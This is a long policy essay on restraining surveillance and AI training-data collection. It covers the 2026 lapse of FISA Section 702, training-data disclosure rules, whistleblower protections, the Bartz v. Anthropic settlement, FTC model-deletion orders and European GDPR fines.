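By early June, members of Congress seemed close to agreeing on a three-year renewal of Section 702 with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting Director of National Intelligence. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), even Democrats close to the agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) reports that Trump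 made a deal harder still by tying his support to an election bill.

On 11 June the House rejected an extension of FISA Section 702 by 198 to 218. The law expired at the end of the next day, its first lapse since Congress passed it in 2008. Miller (2026), in *Congress Fails to Renew FISA Section 702, Creating Surveillance Uncertainty*, reported the tally and concluded that new surveillance would halt, but new surveillance continued.

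Collection continued because of a transition clause. As the Congressional Research Service explains, orders and directives already in force remain valid until their own expiry dates, and the court's approval runs until 17 March 2027. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. It could challenge a directive in court, but the FISA Court held in 2008 that directives issued under an expired predecessor of Section 702 were still enforceable. Companies also remain protected from lawsuits over their cooperation.

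Supporters of the law warned of grave consequences. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican leader's office, quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as writing that losing or reducing these powers would "significantly impair U.S. security". But he was describing the loss of the powers, and the lapse did not immediately end them. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily have avoided.

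The lapse would limit collection after March 2027, when the agencies would generally need an individual FISA order for each target whose messages they wanted from an American company. They obtained such orders for only about 600 targets in 2025. Six days before the lapse, Cotton and another senior Republican, Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging him to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. Expiry could therefore move some collection to a legal basis with no court involved, much as the NSA replaced its internet-metadata programme with collection abroad.

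### The defence bill

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which gave supporters of Section 702 a reason to renew it quickly. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. If Congress waits, Himes said, "it's going to be a very different 702". He was warning that his own party's victory would lead to stricter rules. Warner also wants a renewal this year, while Wyden opposes one without major reforms.

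Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Congress passes that bill every year, and few members would vote against it over one surveillance clause. On 12 November, the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders not to attach the renewal (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described it as open on 4 December.

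### What the expiry date achieved

An expiry date means that a law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. If Section 702 had been permanent, its supporters could have kept it by blocking every bill to change it. Because it expires, they need a majority in both chambers, and critics can demand concessions in return for their votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that most changes to the law have come through renewals. The 2024 renewal, for example, required the FBI to get approval for every search for an American. Executive Order 12333 has no expiry date, and Congress has never had to hold a comparable debate about it.

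Supporters can use the deadline too. Wyden says that for more than 20 years they have presented renewal bills shortly before the deadline and warned of disaster if Congress does not pass them unchanged. Renewals can also widen the law. In 2024 Congress expanded the range of businesses that the government can compel to help, and Wyden argues that the new wording could cover anyone with access to a Wi-Fi router or a server. The Biden administration promised to use the new power only in a narrow set of secret circumstances, but that promise does not bind later administrations.

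The deadline was less successful at forcing disclosure. The oversight board's study of Section 702 and ODNI's annual statistics both appeared shortly before the April expiry date, but the court's ruling, which was more likely to hurt the case for renewal, stayed secret. The FBI told the Cato Institute (2026), which had requested records of violations, that it would release the first 128 pages on 15 August, two months after the law was due to expire. Similarly, during the first renewal debate in 2012, the government would not publicly acknowledge that it searched Section 702 data for information about Americans.

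The secrecy in 2026 also departed from recent practice. ODNI (2025) published the previous year's ruling after 178 days, just inside the 180-day limit. *Senators* (2026), relying on reporting by *WIRED*, says that in October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded that the administration explain the delay and name the officials responsible by 6 November. Wyden has also introduced a bill that would require the ruling to be published within 14 days of the bill becoming law (PolicyRisk's *A bill to amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*). A stronger rule would make renewal depend on disclosure, for example by barring a vote until the court's latest ruling had been public for 60 days. This would give the officials who most wanted renewal a reason to publish quickly.

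The transition clause greatly weakened the deadline. It sensibly prevented an abrupt loss of intelligence, but it also meant that missing the deadline had no effect on the agencies for nine months. The older case of Section 215, the law behind the phone-records programme, is more troubling. It expired in March 2020, but the government can still use it for investigations that began earlier. Wyden says collection under these expired powers more than quadrupled over the past year.

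Legislators could put an expiry date on a developer's permit to train on private conversations, or on a copyright exception for AI training. They would have to decide what happens to models already trained by that date. If a developer could keep selling models trained before its permit expired, it would have a strong incentive to train on as much data as possible before then, and would lose little if legislators did not renew the permit.

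### What changed after Snowden

Edward Snowden's documents gave some people the evidence they needed to challenge surveillance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because the challengers could only speculate that the government was intercepting their messages. The leaked Verizon order appeared four months later. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the NSA had its call records, and it won the 2015 ruling against the phone-records programme.

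Criminal defendants also benefited from the disclosures. The government's lawyer had assured the Supreme Court that prosecutors told defendants when evidence came from Section 702. Prosecutors had not been doing so, and they began only in late 2013, after the disclosures led officials to re-examine the policy. Agron Hasbajrami, the defendant in the New York case on searches for Americans, got his notice in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty and begun his sentence. Without the change in policy, the courts might never have considered whether such a search needs a warrant.

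Congress responded in 2015 by ending the bulk collection of phone records, creating the amicus system and requiring the government to review important FISA Court opinions for release. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee revealed the agencies' use of bulk personal datasets in March 2015. The Investigatory Powers Act then set detailed rules for those datasets and gave them a clear legal basis. Google and other companies encrypted the links between their data centres after the documents indicated that the NSA and GCHQ were tapping them. This protected people everywhere, unlike most of the American legal reforms, which protected only Americans.

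Targeted collection continued to grow. The government reported 89,138 Section 702 targets for 2013 and almost four times as many for 2025. Congress considered the Section 702 programme valuable, and it survived the public disclosure that ended another programme with little demonstrated value and a weak legal basis.

The disclosures also caused harm. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had done tremendous damage to national security and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with programmes affecting privacy. Much of its evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check how serious the damage was. It may be true both that the public needed some of the documents and that Snowden took far more than those.

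### Official statistics and a missing estimate

ODNI has published annual statistics on surveillance every year since 2014, and the law now requires them. The figures reveal trends that were once secret, but they depend on what officials choose to define and record. For example, nobody can publish a refusal rate for sensitive FBI searches unless the FBI records refusals. The Justice Department's inspector general recommended that the FBI keep a spreadsheet of all requests for its deputy director to approve such searches, including those he refused. According to Wyden, the FBI declined because this would "require additional resources".

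Companies also publish transparency reports, but they are allowed to give the number of national security demands only in bands, such as 0 to 499, so a reader can't tell whether a company received one demand or 400.

The most important missing figure is the number of Americans whose messages the agencies hold under Section 702. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall asked for an estimate in 2011. The intelligence agencies' inspector general replied in 2012 that the NSA said its inspector general's office lacked the capacity for the work, and that reviewing the messages would violate Americans' privacy. Officials later agreed to produce an estimate, but in 2017 the new Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, said it was not feasible.

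Analysts could make a rough estimate from relatively few messages. If they examined 10,000 chosen at random and found that 10 per cent involved an American, the margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.6 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 9.4 and 10.6 per cent. The NSA examined a larger sample in 2011, when Judge Bates's approval of upstream collection depended on it.

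The NSA's privacy objection has some merit. An email address often doesn't reveal its owner's nationality, so analysts might have to investigate people they would otherwise ignore. In 2022 Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University proposed a cryptographic method to avoid this. The agency knows which accounts appear in its collection, and email companies know roughly where their users are. The method would let them calculate how many of those accounts belong to people in the United States without showing each other their lists. The result would miss Americans abroad and include foreign visitors, but Congress would have a much better idea of the scale than it has now.

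### What developers must publish about training data

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

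The Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers every stage of training. The developer names the large public datasets it used and says whether it licensed data, bought it from others, used its customers' data or generated synthetic data. It describes its crawlers and says when they collected data. It explains how it respected copyright owners' objections and removed illegal content.

Much of the detail is coarse. The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. The largest dataset in the middle band could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The developer also lists the top 10 per cent of the domains it crawled itself, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. If it crawled 20 million domains, 18 million could go unlisted, and the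 nurse's small website would almost certainly be among them. A newspaper would probably find its domain on the list, but the list would not show which articles the developer copied.

A developer could also use a pirated library without naming it. The developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used in training. Suppose a developer used ten trillion tokens of public text, including two million pirated books of 100,000 tokens each. The books would come to 200 billion tokens, or 2 per cent, so a general description would be enough. The developer could therefore leave a collection like LibGen unnamed even if its chief executive had considered the collection valuable enough to approve its use.

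California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developers bought or licensed it, and when they collected it. The law sets no percentage threshold for naming sources, but it also sets no standard form or specific penalty. It exempts systems built for national security and available only to the federal government, so Californians would learn nothing from these summaries about a model that an intelligence agency had fine-tuned on their messages.

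In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but said xAI had not shown that its datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, were distinctive enough to qualify.

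Bernal's reasoning suggests a sensible boundary for trade secrets. How much of each source a developer uses and how it filters the text may well give it an advantage over competitors. Competitors would learn little from knowing that it used a widely available library of pirated books. That information would mainly help authors decide whether to sue, and the risk of a lawsuit does not make a fact a trade secret.

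Published summaries vary widely in how much detail they give. Hugging Face filled in the European template for SmolLM3, a small open model trained on about 11 trillion tokens. It could name its main sources because they were public, including the educational web collection by Penedo and colleagues. The nurse could download that collection and search it for her website's address. The statements that OpenAI and Anthropic posted under AB 2013 describe their data mostly in broad categories. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a technical description from August 2025, similarly uses terms that almost any large developer could use: information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

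A statement like that confirms that a developer uses customers' data or licensed material, which helps regulators decide what to ask, but it doesn't help an author find out whether the developer copied her work. A search tool would do that better than a longer summary. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released OLMoTrace, which matches an answer from its OLMo models against their complete training text within seconds. A developer with confidential data could offer a narrower service that accepted a web address or a passage and reported only whether it was in the training data. The developer would need to limit searches so that competitors could not reconstruct the dataset, and an auditor would have to check the answers.

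### Employees who report problems

Employees can reveal what a summary leaves out. Engineers at Meta knew about its use of LibGen long before any author did. But employees who speak up risk their jobs, and in intelligence agencies they may also risk prison.

A 1998 law lets employees of American intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to the congressional committees, but generally only after they have gone to an inspector general and the agency's head has had a chance to respond. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, raised concerns about waste and surveillance with his superiors, congressional staff and the Defense Department's inspector general, and later spoke to a journalist. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. They dropped those charges the next year, when he pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason he did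 not rely on official channels.

AI researchers have no comparable duty of state secrecy, but they sign confidentiality agreements. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose vested shares unless they promised in writing not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to the authorities or to managers with the power to investigate. The act would rarely protect an engineer who reported the use of pirated books. The state's general whistleblower law might protect the engineer, if he or she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law and told a public agency or a manager. The European Union has for several years protected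 people who report data protection violations, and since August 2026 it has also protected those who report violations of the AI Act.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers tested how much staff may tell outsiders. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

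The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, the outside evaluator, was done, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can have a legitimate rule about how staff share confidential information, and an employee can break it while trying to help an evaluator. Whether dismissal was fair depends on what the researchers shared, what they were allowed to share, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. That information isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

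The dispute matters for any plan to inspect training data, although it was not about such data as far as the published accounts show. An auditor trying to learn about an undeclared dataset needs engineers who will talk without first asking what is confidential. California's frontier AI law protects reports to public authorities and to some people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator like METR. Legislators could extend this protection to reports made to approved evaluators and require the evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. They could also let an independent body examine the evidence when a company dismisses someone after such a conversation.

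## Deletion orders, fines and settlements

Disclosure and whistleblowing restrain an organisation only if exposure can have consequences for it. For a company, these could be a fine, a damages payment or an order to delete the data it took. They usually come years after the company has begun to benefit from that data.

### When collecting still pays

Let G be what an organisation expects to gain by taking data unlawfully instead of getting it lawfully. Let p be the probability that somebody catches and punishes it, and F the size of the penalty. An organisation that cares only about its own interests will hold back if

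p × F > G

Suppose a developer can download a million pirated books today, or buy and scan them over the next year for $20 million. Having them a year earlier is worth $180 million to it, so G is $200 million. (All the figures are illustrative.) If the penalty is $1.5 billion and the chance of paying it is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is $150 million and the developer downloads the books. At 20 per cent, the expected penalty is $300 million and it buys them.

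Delay makes the same penalty much weaker. If the developer pays four years later and can earn 30 per cent a year on the money until then, $1.5 billion costs it only about $525 million in today's terms. With a 20 per cent chance of paying, the expected cost is $105 million, and downloading is again the cheaper option. A court could reverse this by also taking away the models that the developer trained on the books. If losing them cost another $600 million in today's terms, the expected cost would rise to $225 million. Deleting only the book files would add almost nothing to the expected cost, because a trained model works without them.

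Few companies calculate this explicitly, and many obey the law without calculating at all. But they may have to compete with one that does.

### Why agencies seldom had to worry

American intelligence agencies could long treat p as close to zero, because secrecy kept the people affected out of court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702, Clapper v. Amnesty International, ruling by five votes to four that the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that was "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito listed five things that would all have to happen before the plaintiffs were injured, though only the government knew how likely each one was. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the FISA Court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own messages among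 them.

Some plaintiffs had already spent money on flights to meet sources in person instead of emailing them. Alito replied that they could not create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. The four dissenters thought the government was very likely to intercept the plaintiffs' communications, given its motives and abilities.

People who did get into court gained little. Two American lawyers for an Islamic charity had unusual luck when the government accidentally gave the charity's legal team a classified document that apparently showed it had monitored the two lawyers' calls. A judge awarded them $20,400 each in 2010. An appeals court cancelled the award in 2012, holding that Congress had not given up the government's immunity from such claims.

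Courts can also punish unlawful surveillance by excluding the evidence from a trial, but they have rarely done so. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the bulk phone-records programme was illegal but upheld the conviction of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group, because it found that the records had not tainted the evidence against him. The New York judge who held that searches for Americans presumptively require a warrant also refused to exclude the evidence against Agron Hasbajrami, because the agents had relied on the law in good faith, and his conviction stood. In Europe, legislators overrode the order for Europol to erase data, and did so before the order's main deadline arrived.

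### How Anthropic acquired its books

Developers run a greater risk than agencies because authors can check whether a pirated library contains their books and sue a developer that used it. The most expensive case so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the company's conduct in detail.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. That month or the next, one of them, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. In June he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror. The company could have bought books from many suppliers, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

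Anthropic put the files in a central library and planned to "store everything forever". Engineers trained various models on selections from the pirated collections and could also access the books for other purposes. The company later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept them even after deciding not to train on them again. Its staff, like intelligence officers with their records, saw no compelling reason to delete a book.

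In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had led partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little trouble as possible. That spring he wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic.

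### Lawful training, unlawful library

In his June 2025 ruling, Alsup assessed each use of the books separately. He held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He assumed in the authors' favour that the models had memorised their books, but the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. They also argued that models would produce large numbers of competing books. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. In the case against Meta, Judge Chhabria took the harm from such competition much more seriously.

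Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic owned, but keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic argued that the library was only a step towards training, but it had kept books that it never used, or no longer needed, for training. Although he did not have to decide the point, Alsup doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it.

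The ruling therefore made Anthropic liable for how it got the books, not for what it gained by training on them, so a competitor that trained an identical model on copies bought second-hand would owe the authors nothing.

The potential damages were still enormous. American copyright law allows at least $750 for each registered work in ordinary cases and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In July Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. For the 482,460 works eventually covered, the ordinary minimum would be about $362 million and the maximum about $72 billion. *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, mentions possible damages in the hundreds of billions, which would require far more works than the final list contains.

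### What the settlement paid for and what it left alone

The two sides settled before the trial due in December 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín signed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) on 20 July, after Alsup had retired. It confirmed a payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. She rejected complaints that this was too little, because the authors could have lost at trial or spent years on appeals. By April, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works. After the lawyers' fees and other costs that the National Law Review lists, about $2,850 remains for each work on the list, and many authors must share that with a publisher.

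Most of the more than seven million files Anthropic downloaded led to no payment. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* explains that many were duplicates or not books, and that many titles had never been registered with the US Copyright Office. Owners of unregistered books can still sue, but they generally can't claim the fixed damages that made this case worth bringing. The nurse's essay on night shifts, published on her own website without a book number or a registration, would not have qualified for payment.

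The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and every copy made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. The company must certify the destruction in writing, but may keep anything that the law or a court order requires it to preserve. It also keeps its scans of purchased books. The clause does not mention Books3.

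The settlement did not affect any model. One author asked for Anthropic's models to be deleted, and Martínez-Olguín replied that the settlement could not provide this. In the agreement, Anthropic states that it did not use any part of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror to train any model it has released commercially. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company used pirated books to train Claude. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained models on parts of both libraries and of Books3, but those models may have been for research only. No trial tested the company's statement, and Anthropic had withdrawn from evidence a spreadsheet that showed what went into its training runs.

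The timing of the payment mattered as much as its size. When Anthropic downloaded the books, it had not yet released Claude, and its first large funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. A $1.5 billion bill would have put it out of business. By June 2025, according to Alsup's ruling, Claude was bringing in more than $1 billion a year, so the settlement cost less than eighteen months' revenue, which was still a heavy bill but one the company could agree to pay. The agreement let it pay in four instalments over up to two years, with two of them due sooner if it raised at least $5 billion in a funding round.

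A start-up may therefore have little to fear from a late penalty. If it fails, it has no money for the authors to collect, and if it succeeds, partly because of the data, it can afford to pay.

### Orders to destroy models

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models built with wrongly obtained data, which also removes the benefit of having collected it. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces it to a 2019 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The company had to delete any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from the data.

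In 2021 the commission applied the remedy to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the app switched on face recognition automatically for most users, and the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' pictures, and had 90 days to destroy the models.

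In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a diet app for children, settled a case about children's data. They had to destroy any work product that used the illegally collected data (FTC, 2022) and pay $1.5 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*). By 2023 CyberScoop had counted five FTC cases that required this kind of deletion, including one that made Amazon's camera company Ring delete algorithms derived from customers' videos. The legal study *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* finds that regulators and litigants have since sought the remedy in a wider range of cases.

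Destroying the whole model avoids the weaknesses of unlearning, which may only hide what a model has learned. The words "in part" could also cover a later model trained on the first one's output. But these orders concerned fairly specialised products. A frontier model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and hospitals, schools and businesses may depend on it. A regulator would hesitate to shut it down over a small share of its training data, and a developer that expects this will not be deterred. A more credible order would give the developer time to train a replacement without the data and require it to give up any profits it makes from the old model in the meantime.

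Deletion also achieves less if the case takes too long. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. OkCupid did not ask the users, and its privacy policy did not allow the transfer. The FTC began investigating after a newspaper report in 2019 and announced a settlement on 30 March 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai then confirmed, twelve years after receiving the photos, that it had deleted them and the models trained on them. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models. By 2026, face-recognition models from the mid-2010s would have been worth little.

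OkCupid and its parent company paid nothing, since the FTC can't impose fines for a first violation of this kind. The settlement didn't order anyone to delete data either. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained open. Still, a developer's lawyers would reasonably think that having to delete a model is less likely now than they thought in 2023.

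### European fines and their appeals

The GDPR lets European regulators impose much larger penalties, up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Fines in AI cases have so far been well below that limit, and courts have spent years deciding who had the power to impose them.

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the main grounds were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not told people enough about it. The regulator also ordered a public information campaign. OpenAI objected that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. Italian revenue is a poor basis for judging a fine over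 training data, because a company that trains on Italians' data can sell the model everywhere. The fine equalled roughly a day and a half of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2024, which was about $3.7 billion.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had opened a European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, which made the Irish regulator responsible for supervising it across the EU. Whether the original training was lawful is therefore still unanswered, although several generations of models have been released since.

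Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record on generative AI as one fine and "zero survivors". This count omits Italy's €5 million fine in 2025 against Luka, the maker of the chatbot Replika. But that fine mainly concerned how Luka handled users' data and checked their ages, and the regulator opened a separate inquiry into training.

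Britain's case against Clearview AI has taken even longer. Clearview, an American company, copied pictures of people from websites and social media to build a face-recognition database, and it sells access to that database. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, according to its statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal overturned the fine because it found that the ICO lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal* (2025) notes that the first tribunal must now consider Clearview's other arguments, but in December Clearview got permission to take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal.

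Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview more than €90 million in total. When the Dutch authority imposed its €30.5 million fine in 2024, it said that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct and that it would look into holding the directors personally responsible. A fine on a company with no offices or assets in Europe is hard to collect, so even a large one may have an expected cost close to zero.

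### A price for data, or a push towards licences

Critics can argue, with some support from the figures, that the Anthropic settlement merely set a price for taking books. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal with a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, that paid $5,000 a book for three years of AI training, half of it to the author. Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book, several years late and without having to negotiate licences.

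The settlement gave Anthropic much less than a licence would have. It covers only what the company did before 25 August 2025, and authors can still sue over later copying or over anything its models produce. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. Its realistic lawful alternative was to buy and scan second-hand books, rather than pay $5,000 for each licence. Assuming an illustrative $20 to buy and scan a used copy, the $3,000 Anthropic paid for each listed work was 150 times as much. Even spread across all seven million files, the settlement comes to about $214 each. A developer that expects to be sued now has good reason to avoid the well-known pirate libraries.

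It is harder to show that the settlement led to licensing, because many large deals came before it. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year, and News Corp made a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon agreed in May 2025 to pay *The New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Developers signed these contracts while it was still unclear whether training was fair use, and some also wanted things that copying could not provide, such as fresh news and reliable access to a site.

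The link between lawsuits and licences is clearest in music. The major record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. In autumn 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both companies. The settlements included licences for new products. Each record company owned a large catalogue and could license many songs in a single agreement, whereas Meta had found nobody who could do the same for books.

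Anthropic's history suggests that legal risk changes how a developer gets its data. The company became uneasy about pirated books and hired Turvey to find another source before the authors sued it, although music publishers had already sued it over song lyrics in October 2023. But it dropped the licensing talks and bought used books, which paid the booksellers and not the authors. Alsup later ruled that this was lawful. His ruling therefore gives developers a reason to buy copies of books that are available to anyone, and a licence remains optional unless higher courts disagree with him about training.

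There is no second-hand market for private archives, office documents or small websites. Large owners such as Reddit can block crawlers, hire lawyers and sell access. The nurse can do none of this effectively, and a lawsuit over one unregistered essay would cost her far more than she could win. Both p and F are close to zero for her essay.
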